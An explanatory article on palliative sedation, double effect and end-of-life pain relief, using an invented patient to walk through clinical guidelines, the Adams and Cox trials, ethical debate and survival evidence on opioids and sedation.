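# Palliative sedation and symptom relief at the cost of consciousness or lifespan

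## What palliative sedation is and what it costs the patient

Palliative sedation is the monitored use of drugs meant to lower a patient's consciousness to relieve suffering that nothing else relieves. It is part of palliative care, which aims to keep people with life-shortening illnesses comfortable, and doctors use it mostly in the last days before death. Some patients become drowsy but can still talk, while others sleep until they die. Palliative care doctors broadly accept the practice, but it remains contested because it reduces awareness, may in some circumstances shorten life, and can look much like euthanasia to a relative at the bedside.

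Helen, an invented patient, is 68 and has advanced lung cancer, with about ten days to live. Her doctors have tried to relieve her severe breathlessness with morphine, oxygen, steroids and draining the fluid around her lung, but she still feels for most of the day that she is suffocating. Her mind is clear, and she asks her doctors to keep her asleep until she dies.

### Depth and duration

The European Association for Palliative Care (EAPC) revised its guidance on palliative sedation after two rounds of voting by an international panel of experts. Surges, Brunsch and colleagues (2024), in *Revised European Association for Palliative Care (EAPC) recommended framework on palliative sedation*, define palliative sedation as the monitored, proportional use of medications intended to reduce consciousness, with the aim of relieving refractory suffering in patients with life-limiting disease. Because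 the reduction in consciousness must be intended, the definition excludes drowsiness that is only a side effect of a painkiller. It also excludes deep sedation for moderate symptoms, since proportional sedation goes no further than the suffering requires.

Sedation varies in depth and duration. Its depth ranges from light sedation, in which the patient rouses to a voice, to deep sedation, in which she does not. Intermittent sedation has a planned end, while continuous sedation does not. Doctors may use intermittent sedation to carry a patient through the days before another treatment starts to work, or to give her a rest from a situation she cannot bear at the moment. Helen might sleep deeply for one night and wake for breakfast, or doze lightly for the whole ten days.

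She is asking for continuous deep sedation, the far end of both scales, which would keep her unconscious until death. In proportional sedation, the doctor chooses a point on those scales by a rule, sedating the patient only as deeply and for as long as relief requires. For some patients this rule also leads to continuous deep sedation, but only because lighter sedation has failed or plainly will fail.

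### When suffering is refractory

Surges and colleagues call suffering refractory when no available method is likely to bring adequate relief within an acceptable time and without unacceptable adverse effects. Suppose Helen's oncologist proposes radiotherapy to open a blocked airway. If it takes two weeks to work and she has ten days to live, it does not count as an alternative to sedation, though the same symptom could be treatable in a patient with months to live. A much higher dose of morphine might ease her breathing, but it would not count either if it left her confused and vomiting.

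The patient must also find the suffering intolerable. According to the EAPC's summary of the framework, clinicians determine whether the suffering is untreatable, and the patient or her representative determines whether it is intolerable. Juth, Lindblad and colleagues (2010) had objected in *European Association for Palliative Care (EAPC) framework for palliative sedation* that the earlier version did not make clear how refractory symptoms related to intolerable suffering, and therefore which conditions were necessary and which sufficient. The revised wording requires both untreatable and intolerable suffering. If Helen asks for sedation, her doctors must still find her suffering untreatable, and they cannot decide for her that it is intolerable.

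Breathlessness like hers is a typical reason for sedation, though not the most frequent. *Palliative sedation*, the Swiss palliative care society's revised recommendations by Beauverd, Mazzoli and colleagues, collects the ranges from earlier studies: delirium in 41 to 83 percent of cases, pain in 25 to 65 percent and breathlessness in 16 to 59 percent. Many patients have more than one of these, and a combination can be refractory even when each symptom alone would be bearable. Existential suffering (distress about meaning, dignity, dependence or death) is a harder case because it can come and go, and people sometimes adapt to it.

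### The procedure

A physician with palliative care expertise examines Helen without delay and, where possible, assesses her case with nurses and other professionals. If anyone doubts that the team has considered every other treatment, Surges and colleagues strongly recommend consulting specialists. Beauverd and colleagues also ask whether family, social or spiritual troubles are making the distress worse, and how soon the patient will die.

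The answer to the last question matters a good deal for Helen, because ten days falls between the national limits. The Swiss recommendations allow palliative sedation for patients with up to four weeks to live, but continuous deep sedation only for those with a week at most, so a Swiss doctor would have to begin with something less than Helen asks for, whatever her symptoms. Dutch doctors work with a two-week limit, according to NL Times' *Dutch use of end-of-life sedation rises, prompting calls for closer oversight* (2026). The EAPC doesn't specify a period.

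**Consent.** Helen can decide for herself, so her doctors explain the aim, method, benefits and risks of sedation in as much detail as she wants, and go ahead only if she agrees. If she had lost the capacity to decide, they would turn to her advance directive, a document recording her treatment wishes for such a time. Without one, they would consider what she had said earlier, or ask her legal representative or those closest to her what she would have wanted. If she had left no record of her wishes and had no representative, they would by default act in her best interest by keeping her comfortable, with sedation if necessary.

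The patient's family joins the discussion if she consents. Beauverd and colleagues insist that sedation is for the patient's suffering and not for anyone else's, since a restless patient may distress the people around her without being in distress herself. The family should have the chance to say goodbye before the first dose.

**Choice of drug.** Doctors usually start with a benzodiazepine, a type of drug that strengthens the brain's inhibitory signals and in small doses treats anxiety and sleeplessness. Midazolam is the standard one because doctors can control its effect well. To wake a patient at a planned time, they stop the drug about half an hour beforehand if it runs into a vein, or two hours beforehand if it runs under the skin. If midazolam alone is not enough, they add a sedating antipsychotic such as levomepromazine. The third step is propofol, an anesthetic used in surgery, which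 should be given by an anesthetist or someone else experienced in its use.

**Gradual adjustment.** The doctor starts with a low dose, waits for the effect and then raises it in steps. Beauverd and colleagues suggest a test dose first, which also lets the patient find out what the drug feels like. Light sedation comes before deep sedation except in emergencies such as massive bleeding or suffocation. Suppose that on the first evening Helen dozes, opens her eyes when her daughter speaks, and says the choking feeling has gone. Under the principle of proportionality, the doctor should not raise the dose further, even though Helen asked for unbroken sleep. The EAPC's guidance makes deeper sedation an option when lighter sedation does not relieve the suffering, so a preference for unconsciousness is not sufficient by itself.

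**Monitoring.** Nurses follow the depth of sedation with a scale. The one that Beauverd and colleagues recommend is the RASS-PAL, a version of the Richmond Agitation-Sedation Scale adapted from intensive care to palliative care. It runs from +4, a patient who is violent, through 0, alert and calm, to −5. The lower half is the part that matters for sedation:

| Score | State | What the nurse observes |
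|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alert and calm | |
| −1 | Drowsy | Wakes to a voice, with eye contact for at least 10 seconds |
| −2 | Light sedation | Wakes to a voice, with eye contact for less than 10 seconds |
| −3 | Moderate sedation | Moves or opens eyes to a voice, without eye contact |
| −4 | Deep sedation | No response to a voice, but some movement to light touch |
| −5 | Not rousable | No response to voice or light touch |

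The scale measures responses, so it cannot show directly whether a patient at −4 still feels short of breath. Nurses therefore also watch her face and breathing for signs of distress. Surges and colleagues ask for a check at least every 20 minutes until sedation is adequate. If sedation is continuous, they then ask for at least three checks a day, while the Swiss minimum for this later period is one. The EAPC panel agreed that in the final stage of life, the only critical observations are those that concern comfort.

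**Fluids.** A patient who sleeps all day cannot drink. Both the European and the Swiss recommendations treat artificial hydration, meaning fluids by drip or tube, as a separate decision from sedation. The separation matters more the longer she has to live. If she has hours left, a drip will hardly affect when she dies, but if she has weeks left, the lack of fluids could cause her death.

Treatment for other symptoms goes on throughout. Helen keeps her morphine.

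### Opioid relief and aid in dying

That morphine is one reason outsiders confuse the practices. Doctors often give an opioid, a painkiller of the morphine family, alongside the sedative, and both drugs can make a patient sleepy. Aid in dying, which means giving or prescribing a drug to end a patient's life at the patient's request, adds to the confusion because it too can begin with the patient falling asleep. The practices differ in four ways.

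| | Aim | Usual drug | How the doctor sets the dose | When it has succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid relief | Less pain or breathlessness | Morphine or a similar drug | Upward until the symptom eases or side effects prevent it | The patient is comfortable, preferably awake |
| Palliative sedation | Relief through lowered consciousness | Midazolam or another benzodiazepine | Upward until the suffering stops, and no further | The patient is comfortable at the lightest level that works |
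| Aid in dying | Death | A barbiturate, or a sedative with a muscle relaxant | High enough to be sure of causing death | The patient has died |

The table's drugs for aid in dying are those used in the Netherlands. *Vierde evaluatie Wet toetsing levensbeëindiging op verzoek en hulp bij zelfdoding* (van der Heide, Legemaate, Onwuteaka-Philipsen and colleagues, 2023), the official review of the country's euthanasia law, lists the first choice in professional guidelines for each act: a benzodiazepine for palliative sedation, a barbiturate for assisted suicide, and a muscle relaxant combined with a sedative for euthanasia. The muscle relaxant blocks signals from nerves to muscles, including those that move the chest, and relieves no symptoms. A doctor who gives it to a dying patient without breathing support can only intend to end the patient's life. A barbiturate is less clear evidence of that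 intent because it is itself a sedative, so the intent has to be judged from the dose.

The opposite error is to use opioids as sedatives. Drowsiness is a side effect of morphine, and a doctor who raises the dose just to make the patient sleep is using the wrong drug. Surges and colleagues explicitly say that opioids should not be used to sedate. If an opioid has accidentally put a patient to sleep, Beauverd and colleagues say the doctor should either lower the dose so that the patient wakes or go through the whole decision procedure retrospectively.

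Sedation differs most sharply from aid in dying in what counts as success. If Helen is asleep, comfortable and still alive a week from now, her sedation has gone well, but a doctor who had set out to end her life would have failed.

Statistics Netherlands' *End-of-life care often involves pain or symptom management* gives the results of a survey in which Dutch doctors reported on deaths in 2021. In 30 percent of all deaths, the physician had relieved pain or other symptoms while taking into account that this might shorten life, whether or not it did. In nearly 6 percent, someone had prescribed, supplied or given a drug for the purpose of hastening death. The doctrine of double effect treats the difference between foreseeing a harm and intending it as morally relevant. It holds that one may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a proportionate good, even if it would be wrong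 to intend that harm. Juth and colleagues doubted that the EAPC had justified its firm distinction between sedation and euthanasia, partly because the word "intention" is ambiguous.

### Consciousness and time

Sedation can cost a patient two things, and arguments about it go wrong when they run the two together.

The first is consciousness during the life that remains. If Helen would have been awake for twelve hours a day, ten days of continuous deep sedation take about 120 waking hours from her, even if sedation doesn't shorten her life. Most of those hours would have been bad, which is why she wants to be rid of them, but she also gives up talking to her daughter and the chance to change her mind. Surges and colleagues list the probable loss of the ability to interact as a reason to use sedation cautiously. Outside emergencies, they recommend a planned interruption whenever possible so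 that patient and doctor can reassess. How much Helen loses depends on the depth of sedation. At −2 on the RASS-PAL she can still exchange a few words, but by −3 she no longer makes eye contact, though she may still hear.

Treatment decisions can also shorten a patient's life, even if the patient stays awake. Someone who refuses a ventilator or declines antibiotics for pneumonia may die earlier but remain clear-headed until near the end. A patient may also knowingly accept a dose of morphine that leaves her alert but carries some risk to her breathing.

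Sedation can also take away awareness without shortening life. A patient who is sedated with midazolam for one night and wakes the next morning loses a night's awareness but, if all goes well, no lifespan. A patient whom doctors sedate deeply in the last hours of a massive bleed has almost no time left to lose. Sedation can also both remove awareness and shorten life, most clearly when doctors deeply sedate a patient who might have lived for weeks and give no fluids. Japanese and European researchers have collected survival data on how often sedation shortens life in practice.

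Helen's doctors can tell her with confidence that deep sedation will end her conversations, but they cannot say with the same confidence that it will hasten her death. The distinction affects her decision because a patient might accept losing the ability to converse but refuse a shorter life, or might not mind either.

### How common it is

Surges and colleagues estimate that palliative sedation precedes 10 to 18 percent of the deaths of palliative care patients in Europe, with wide variation between countries and even between institutions. Beauverd and colleagues report that continuous deep sedation in Switzerland rose from 4.7 percent of deaths in 2001 to 17.5 percent in 2013. They add that the numbers may be too high, because doctors who filled in the questionnaires may have misunderstood the term. They also quote regional rates of 24.4 percent for German-speaking, 26.9 percent for French-speaking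 and 34.4 percent for Italian-speaking Switzerland. A national average cannot be lower than the rate in every region, so the national and regional figures must come from different groups of deaths or different methods.

In any country, the reported rate of continuous deep sedation depends heavily on which deaths are counted. *Deep and continuous sedation until death in the French overseas departments* reports that doctors used it in 128 of 1,082 deaths (11.8 percent) between March 2020 and February 2021, but that total excludes sudden deaths, which leave no time to consider sedation. If a third of all deaths there were sudden, the same 128 cases would be about 8 percent of all deaths. An older comparison of European countries, cited in *Physicians' Experiences and Perceptions of Environmental Factors Affecting Their Practices*, gives rates from 2.1 percent in Denmark to 8.5 percent in Italy.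 Those rates are not directly comparable with the French 11.8 percent because they are based on all deaths, including sudden ones.

Researchers also differ on what to count as sedation. *Palliative sedation rate for noncancer terminally ill patients at home in Japan* (Shionozaki, Yamamoto and Hamano, 2025) reports sedation in 7 of 195 deaths, or 3.6 percent, compared with 14 to 35 percent in earlier studies of cancer patients. The researchers counted intermittent sedation as well as continuous deep sedation, which only three of the seven received. They excluded patients on low daily doses of midazolam, some of whom another team might have counted as lightly sedated. German specialists, in *Expert-approved best practice recommendations on the use of sedative drugs*, distinguish the use of sedative drugs from "intentional sedation", which would change how more patients are classified.

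Even the meaning of "continuous" is unsettled. *Defining "Continuous Deep Sedation" Using Treatment Protocol* quotes the Japanese guideline, which applies the word to sedation without a specified plan to stop and requires doctors to keep reviewing whether deep sedation is still necessary. Others reserve the term "continuous deep sedation until death" for sedation that doctors intend from the start to continue until death. If Helen's doctors deeply sedated her on Monday, intending to wake her on Thursday, and she died on Wednesday, one researcher would record continuous deep sedation until death and another would record intermittent sedation interrupted by her death.

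The Netherlands has the longest series of figures on continuous deep sedation, from surveys of physicians about random samples of deaths. *The rising frequency of continuous deep sedation in the Netherlands* gives 8.2 percent of all deaths in 2005, 12.3 percent in 2010 and 18.3 percent in 2015, and *Changes in the use of continuous deep sedation in the Netherlands* adds 23 percent from the latest national report. The 2005 figure is somewhat uncertain, since an earlier analysis, *Continuous deep sedation for patients nearing death in the Netherlands*, put it at 7.1 percent, but this difference of about one point is too small to explain a rise of about fifteen points.

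The newest figures come from pharmacies, so they do not depend on how physicians interpret a questionnaire. NL Times reports that among Dutch patients who received medication at home, the share of deaths with palliative sedation rose from 19.9 percent in 2015 to 28 percent in 2025. No national total exists because hospitals keep no standard record, but one specialist guessed that the share was 40 percent of all deaths or more. The surveys also show an increase, so it is unlikely that the rise reflects only a change in how sedation is labeled.

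Its causes are less clear. The 2015 survey found no major change in who dies or of what, and suggested examining whether "refractory" is being interpreted more broadly and whether patients and doctors increasingly want to control the dying process. Dutch ministers attribute it to better recognition of refractory symptoms and to the expectations of patients and relatives. Sabine Netters, a palliative care specialist, suspects that clinicians short of time sometimes sedate too soon, when they could have relieved symptoms while keeping the patient awake.

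## Morphine that may shorten life: the papal address and the Adams trial of 1957

Helen takes morphine for her breathlessness, and her doctors may have to raise the dose as her cancer advances. A large enough dose can stop a person's breathing. In 1957 a pope and an English judge each said that a doctor may, under certain conditions, give a dying patient a painkiller that might bring death sooner.

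### The pope's answers to the anesthetists

The Italian Society of Anesthesiology held its congress in Rome in October 1956 and sent Pius XII three questions. It asked whether Christians have a general duty to refuse pain relief, whether drugs that take away consciousness are compatible with the Gospel, and whether the dying may have such drugs even when they will probably shorten life. Pius XII (1957) answered the questions in turn in *Trois questions religieuses et morales concernant l'analgésie*.

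Pius found no general duty to suffer. Christians may choose to bear pain as a spiritual discipline, but they have to accept it only when escaping it would mean breaking a moral duty, as with martyrs who could have avoided torture by renouncing their faith. The dying have no greater duty than anyone else. Pius granted that they have a special reason to accept suffering, since Catholic teaching holds that it can atone for sins and they have little time left to do so, but he said this reason concerned the patient and not the doctor. He also thought pain could work against faith, because it exhausts people, makes prayer harder and may lead them into new faults.

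He was stricter about consciousness. He argued that people need reason to recognize and carry out their duties, so nobody should give up awareness without real need. He compared anesthesia with sleep, which also suspends the control of reason. Sleep is normally blameless, but someone with a duty to stay awake may not sleep. In the same way, a patient may accept an anesthetic for surgery, but nobody may take a drug to the point of stupor only for the euphoria.

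Pius allowed doctors to make a dying patient unconscious on four conditions. There had to be a clear medical reason, the patient had to consent, the doctor had to measure the dose and duration carefully, and the patient had to have already met his or her duties, such as settling important business, making a will and going to confession. His examples of medical reasons included violent pain, morbid depression and anguish. He did not think sparing someone a conscious death was reason enough, and he called anesthesia for that sole purpose a regrettable practice.

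Because duties come first, the length of the sedation matters. Suppose Helen has not yet signed a will that provides for her daughter. She could be deeply sedated for one night and sign in the morning, but she would have to sign before continuous deep sedation. If she refused, Pius wanted the doctor to urge her to sign, preferably through someone else. If she still refused and still asked for the drug, the doctor could give it, because she would neglect the duty whether she was awake or asleep. Pius also told doctors to resist anyone who wanted a patient drugged against his wishes to stop him from making certain decisions.

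On lifespan, Pius began from the principle that people have the use of their lives but do not own them. He concluded that nobody may give a drug in order to cause or hasten death, either as an end or as a means. He allowed a drug that relieved pain and, as a separate effect, shortened life if the relief was in reasonable proportion to the loss, no other method would achieve the same result, the dose did not exceed what was practically necessary, and the patient's duties still came first.

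Pius thus held that a patient with a serious enough reason may ask to be made unconscious, but may never ask to die sooner.

### Aquinas and the four conditions

Pius was applying the doctrine of double effect without naming it. *An old principle in a new context* (Breitsameter, 2024) traces the doctrine to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas and his discussion of killing in self-defense. Aquinas held that one act can have two effects, only one of which the person intends. A man who kills an attacker to save his own life intends to survive but does not intend the attacker's death. Aquinas added that the man acts wrongly if he uses more force than his defense requires. Theologians extended the idea to medical cases only in the late Middle Ages and the early modern period.

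Modern writers usually give four conditions. Suppose Helen's breathlessness worsens over several days, and her doctor raises her morphine from 30 mg a day to 45, then 60, then 90. He believes each increase carries a slight risk of slowing her breathing dangerously.

1. The act must be good, or at least neutral, in itself. Giving morphine to a breathless patient is ordinary treatment, at 90 mg as much as at 30. This condition excludes acts that are wrong whatever their results, and defenders of the doctrine count the deliberate killing of an innocent person among them.
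2. The doctor must intend the good effect and not the bad one. He may know that a higher dose is riskier, provided that he raises it to ease her breathing. If he chose 90 mg because 60 mg seemed unlikely to kill her, he would violate this condition even if she survived.
3. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one. Morphine dulls the feeling of suffocation while Helen is alive, so her death would contribute nothing to her relief.
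4. The good effect must be important enough to justify the bad one. If an increase carries a 5 percent chance of costing Helen two of her last ten days, she loses on average about two and a half hours and gains days without choking. The same 5 percent chance of death would cost a patient with two years to live about five weeks on average, which would be far too much for a mild ache.

Breitsameter counts five conditions because he lists the requirement to exhaust less harmful alternatives separately. Most authors treat it as part of proportion. Either way, each dose increase needs its own reason. If Helen is comfortable at 60 mg, going to 90 mg adds risk without adding relief and casts doubt on what the doctor intends.

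### The trials of Dr. Adams and Dr. Cox

A few weeks after the pope's address, John Bodkin Adams, a general practitioner in the English town of Eastbourne, went on trial for murder. His patient Edith Morrell, a wealthy widow of 81, had died in November 1950, more than two years after a stroke that left her partly paralyzed. Adams gave patients large amounts of opiates and asked rich ones for legacies, and local people suspected a connection. The prosecution argued that he had killed Morrell for money with doses that nobody could survive.

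It based this on his prescriptions, which for her last five full days came to about 2,600 mg of morphine and 2,500 mg of heroin. Adams had told the police that he used nearly all of it. But on the second day of the trial, the defense produced the nurses' notebooks, which recorded injections of only about 680 mg of morphine and 1,040 mg of heroin. The prosecution's chief medical witness then changed his theory of how the drugs had killed her, and the other prosecution expert did not accept the new version. The alleged motive was also weak, since Morrell had cut Adams out of her will two months before she died. TIME's *Foreign News* (1957) quoted the judge, Patrick Devlin, as finding it "a most curious situation" that experts had to prove that a murder had happened.

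Devlin told the jury that the prosecution had to prove that Morrell had not died naturally, that someone had killed her, and that the killer had intended her death. He then said that when health can no longer be restored, a doctor may still do what is proper and necessary to relieve pain and suffering, even if the treatment incidentally shortens life. *A Comment on Moor's Case* (Smith, 2000) quotes a further remark, that "no people of common sense" would say a doctor had caused a death because it came at eleven o'clock instead of twelve, or on Monday instead of Tuesday. The jury acquitted Adams in less than an hour.

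The verdict is poor evidence for the doctrine, because the jurors may have thought that Morrell died of old age and a stroke. Adams was also not a model of careful palliative care. According to History Ireland, Devlin described him many years later as probably "a mercenary mercy killer". The trial's lasting result was Devlin's direction to the jury. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard (1997), a speaker credited Devlin with bringing double effect into English law. By then the highest court had supported it. ACT Hansard (1994), the record of an Australian legislature, quotes Lord Goff's judgment in the case of Tony Bland, a patient in a persistent vegetative state. Goff called it an "established rule" that a doctor may give a patient dying of cancer painkillers that he knows will incidentally shorten life.

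The legal basis of the rule is less settled. Devlin thought that in such cases the disease, not the treatment, causes the death. As Smith points out, English murder law normally treats any hastening of death as causing it, and a neighbor who gave Helen the same injection could not argue that her cancer killed her. Appealing to the doctor's intention is also difficult, because an English jury may find that a person intended a result he knew was virtually certain. Smith concludes that doctors have a special defense, whatever the courts call it. In 1999 the judge in the trial of David Moor, another general practitioner, told the jury that a doctor is not guilty of murder if his purpose was to give what he believed was proper treatment for pain, even if he knew it would significantly shorten life. The jury acquitted Moor.

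Nigel Cox, a consultant rheumatologist in Winchester, had no such success in 1992. His patient Lillian Boyes, 70, had rheumatoid arthritis so severe that she screamed at the slightest touch. She was within hours of death and had asked the hospital staff to end her life. *Doctor's dilemma of pain or death* (Marks, 1992) reports that even massive doses of heroin had little effect on her pain. Cox injected potassium chloride, which doctors normally give only to correct a shortage of potassium, and she died within minutes. He recorded the injection in her notes, where a ward sister saw it. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder rather than murder because they could no longer prove what had killed her.

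The defense argued that Cox's primary intention had been to relieve suffering. The judge accepted that this was the right question, since the court in *Regina v Cox* (1992) had to consider the "primary purpose" of the injection. The jury nevertheless convicted Cox by eleven votes to one (Marks, 1992, *Consultant convicted of attempted murder*).

The choice of drug explains the difference from Adams. Potassium chloride does not relieve pain. In a large dose it stops the heart, so it could end Boyes's pain only by killing her. Her death was the means of relief, which double effect rules out however good the motive. Pius had said that his permission did not cover cases in which pain can be removed only by shortening life. If proportion had been the only condition, Cox would have had a strong case, because Boyes was in agony and had very little life left to lose.

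Even a small painkilling component could change the legal position. A doctor named Lodwig gave a cancer patient potassium chloride mixed with lignocaine, a local anesthetic, and the patient also died quickly. Prosecutors charged him with murder but offered no evidence. His defense could argue that potassium chloride speeds up the action of painkillers and that the mixture was therefore treatment.

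According to Smith, an expert told a later disciplinary hearing that Cox could have stayed within the law by putting Boyes into a coma with a large dose of sedative. Boyes would have lost consciousness and then died, much as she did after the potassium chloride. Marks records that Alan Dixon, a rheumatologist who testified for Cox, called the law "a razor's edge". Doctors could ease suffering with treatment that also hastened death, as long as hastening death was not their means of easing it.

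### Mixed intentions and the role of consent

In 1997 the physician Timothy Quill, the lawyer Rebecca Dresser and the philosopher Dan Brock criticized the doctrine of double effect in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a few months after the US Supreme Court had relied on a similar distinction in Vacco v. Quill. They argued that doctors' intentions toward dying patients are often mixed and that others cannot verify them. Suppose Helen's doctor raises her morphine to ease her breathing and also thinks it would be a mercy if she died in the night. He may not know how far that thought affects the dose. If a colleague without that thought gave her the same dose for the same symptoms, it seems odd that one of them should act rightly and the other wrongly.

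Quill and his co-authors also thought the doctrine gave the patient too small a part. They put more weight on her informed consent, the severity of her suffering and the absence of a less harmful alternative. On this view, the doctor may risk hastening Helen's death because she understands and accepts the risk, and what he hopes for when he writes the prescription matters much less.

Breitsameter reaches a similar position by returning to Aquinas's case of self-defense, in which one person benefits and another dies, and the attacker never agreed to the exchange. Helen both gets the relief and bears the risk, so she can weigh them herself. Patients do this whenever they accept chemotherapy or an amputation, and their doctors rarely mention double effect. Breitsameter asks what makes pain relief at the end of life so different that it needs its own doctrine. He also worries that the doctrine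 may permit too much, since a doctor can always claim that he had a good intention and merely accepted the harm.

Defenders such as the physician and ethicist Daniel Sulmasy answer that hoping for something differs from intending it. A son can look forward to an inheritance without intending to kill his father. People act on their intentions and change course when events don't go as planned. Sulmasy therefore suggests that a doctor ask himself whether he would feel he had failed if the patient did not die. As with sedation, a doctor who wanted only relief has succeeded if the patient is comfortable and still alive. Others can partly check his answer by looking at the chart to see whether each dose increase followed a symptom.

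The test works well against a doctor who wants a patient dead for her money, but less well against a compassionate one. Cox could have said truthfully that he would have been delighted if Boyes had survived without pain. A better question for his case is whether the drug could have relieved her pain if she had lived. Morphine could have, but potassium chloride could not. A court can settle this by asking a pharmacologist, without having to establish what the doctor intended.

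A large overdose of morphine is a harder case because it both relieves pain and kills. As with a barbiturate, the court has to judge the doctor's intent from the dose. If 10 mg would have stopped the pain and the doctor gave 200 mg, he needs to explain the other 190 mg. A careful killer could still keep to doses that look reasonable, so Quill and his co-authors are right that some intentions will go undetected. But this is true of other crimes, and courts infer intent from conduct to distinguish murder from manslaughter.

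Defenders also have to say how narrowly a person may describe what he intends. Breitsameter discusses a surgeon who crushes the skull of a fetus to save the mother and claims he intended only to make the skull smaller, a reading Breitsameter calls absurd. Cox might equally have claimed he intended only to stop Boyes's heart and that her death was a side effect. Hardly anyone would believe him, but philosophers have not agreed on a rule that explains why. Morphine is an easier case than either, since the dose can relieve pain without harming anyone. Sedation to unconsciousness is harder than morphine, because the doctor seems to aim at the loss of awareness itself.

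Both sides agree that consent is necessary, and Pius ruled out anesthetizing a competent patient against her will. They disagree about whether consent is enough when the suffering is severe and nothing less harmful would help. Boyes had asked to die, her sons supported her, and heroin had failed. Deep sedation may still have been available. If it had not been, the considerations that Quill and his co-authors favor would seem to justify what Cox did, while Sulmasy would still call it wrong. The argument about double effect is thus largely about whether it is always wrong to kill a suffering person who asks for it. Someone who thinks such killing can be right needs no special doctrine to justify morphine, but anyone who thinks it is always wrong must either distinguish risky pain relief from killing or withhold morphine from patients like Helen.

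Consent also cannot justify treating patients who are unable to give it. A delirious patient moaning in pain cannot agree to anything, yet no one thinks her doctor should withhold morphine. Supporters of the consent view then have to rely on her best interests, and they need some limit on what a doctor may do to serve those interests, which double effect provides.

### Does morphine shorten life?

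This debate assumes that morphine, at the doses dying patients need, can shorten life. If it cannot, a doctor needs no more justification for giving it than for giving any other useful drug. The belief may also leave patients in pain, because fear of hastening death makes some doctors reluctant to prescribe opioids, as Sathornviriyapong, Nagaviroj and Anothaisintawee (2016) observe in *The association between different opioid doses and the survival of advanced cancer*.

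Boland (2022), in *Effect of Opioids on Survival in Patients with Cancer*, describes a systematic review that included 13 studies of patients in their last days or weeks. Higher doses were associated with shorter survival in some studies, longer survival in others, and neither in the rest. Most of the studies were retrospective, and their methods were generally poor. Many set the threshold between "low" and "high" doses at hundreds of milligrams a day, so the low-dose patients were often taking a great deal of morphine too. Such a comparison could easily miss harm from small doses.

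The best of the 13 was a new analysis of existing data on hospice patients, which sorted them into ten groups by dose. Patients in the lowest group received the equivalent of at most 17 mg of intravenous morphine a day and lived for 27 days on average, while those on 20 to 25 mg lived for 12. Above the lowest group, average survival stayed between 7 and 15 days and did not fall as the dose rose. If morphine killed patients in proportion to the dose, those on the most morphine should have died soonest. The numbers would fit a harm that appears in full at about 20 mg and then grows no further, but it is easier to suppose that the patients in the lowest group were less ill.

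Sathornviriyapong and colleagues studied much lower doses. They followed all 317 cancer patients whom doctors at a Bangkok hospital referred to palliative care between 2013 and 2015, of whom 228 died during the study. They averaged each patient's dose every week for three months and every month after that, so that their statistical model could account for changes in dose. Earlier researchers had often recorded only the dose in the last days of life. The study compared periods on more than 30 mg a day of oral morphine or its equivalent with periods on less.

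Patients on the larger doses had a 14 percent higher risk of dying at any given time (hazard ratio 1.14), but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 23 percent lower to 69 percent higher (0.77 to 1.69). The researchers concluded that opioid dose was not associated with shorter survival, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The main comparison also did not adjust for how ill the patients were. Sicker patients tend to need more morphine, so adjustment would probably have lowered the ratio.

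Their doses were also small, with a median of about 6 mg a day by mouth. The Bangkok team counted 10 mg into a vein as equal to 30 mg by mouth, and by that conversion the lowest-dose group in the hospice analysis went up to about 51 mg. Most of the Bangkok patients would have fallen well inside that group, so the two studies can hardly confirm or contradict each other.

One result from Bangkok looks much worse for morphine. Among the 118 patients who had received no other opioid, those on more than 30 mg a day had about four times the risk of death, even after the researchers adjusted for general condition and treatment. But the higher-dose group had only five patients, all of whom died, and the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. They thought it was too early to draw conclusions from it.

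It is hard to tell whether morphine shortens life because patients need more of it as they approach death. Tumors grow, pain and breathlessness get worse, and doctors raise the dose. In a hypothetical hospice where morphine has no effect on survival, every patient takes 20 mg a day until three days before death and then needs 60 mg. A researcher who visited on a Monday would find that everyone on 60 mg was dead by Thursday, while everyone on 20 mg lived longer. The higher dose would appear lethal, even though doctors had raised it because the patients were already dying and their symptoms had worsened.

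Families can make the same mistake at the bedside. Boland describes relatives who see a nurse start a syringe driver, a small pump that delivers drugs under the skin, and see the patient die soon afterward. The nurse started the pump because the patient had become too weak to swallow tablets, which is a sign that death is near.

The Bangkok data contain an example in the opposite direction. Patients with advanced cancer who visited the palliative care clinic had about one third the risk of death of those who did not. This is not good evidence that the clinic prevented two out of three deaths, because people have to be fairly well to travel to a clinic, just as they usually have to be fairly ill to need a lot of morphine.

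Researchers can adjust for illness only as far as they can measure it. In an international study of 1,739 adults with advanced cancer, those on opioids had a 59 percent higher risk of death. Adjusting for a single blood marker of inflammation, C-reactive protein, lowered that figure to 38 percent, removing about a third of the apparent harm. Better measurements might remove some or all of the rest, or some of it might be a real effect of the drugs. A randomized trial could in principle settle this, but it would have to leave some patients in severe pain without opioids.

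The question is more open for people with months or years to live. Six of the seven longer-term studies in the systematic review linked strong opioids or rising doses to shorter survival, and these studies tended to be larger and better. Opioids might shorten survival because some suppress parts of the immune system and some tumors carry opioid receptors. But most patients in the comparison groups did not need opioids, perhaps because their cancers were less aggressive. By contrast, in a study of 5,770 older Americans with advanced pancreatic cancer, median survival was six months for those with opioid prescriptions and four for those without. However, those prescriptions had to cover at least 60 days, so patients who died within a few weeks of diagnosis were unlikely to be in the opioid group.

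For patients in their last days, Boland finds no consistent effect of opioids on survival, but also no high-quality data, and he puts comfort first. Helen's doctor can therefore tell her that more morphine will probably ease her breathing and that nobody has shown that careful increases shorten a life like hers, but he cannot promise that they never do. Double effect is still useful here because it permits him to act without that certainty. A patient with severe cancer pain and two years to live would have more reason than Helen to ask about the risk, though two years of untreated pain would be a lot to endure to avoid a harm that may not exist.

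## Does deep sedation shorten life and relieve distress? The Japanese and European studies

Helen's doctors have the same worry about midazolam that they had about morphine. Too much slows breathing, and a deeply sedated patient may not cough well enough to keep her lungs clear. The doctors also need to know whether Helen would be comfortable, since she could not tell them once she was asleep. The largest studies of survival come from Japan, and a European project called PalSed measured discomfort.

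### Why nobody randomizes patients

Patients qualify for deep sedation only when nothing else relieves their suffering, so a randomized trial would leave the control group to suffer until they died, and many patients would be too delirious to consent. Pallimed's *Palliative sedation and shortened survival* (2009), a post on a palliative care blog, also rules out a trial on ethical grounds.

Researchers compare patients whom doctors chose to sedate with patients they did not, and these groups differ from the outset. *Continuous palliative sedation for patients with advanced cancer* (Prado, Gomes and colleagues, 2018) reports that at a Brazilian cancer center, sedated patients were on average 67.8 years old and the others 76.4. Oncologists or hematologists were in charge of 71 percent of the sedated patients and 46 percent of the others. Any difference in survival between the groups could therefore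 have been due to the patients' age or their cancers.

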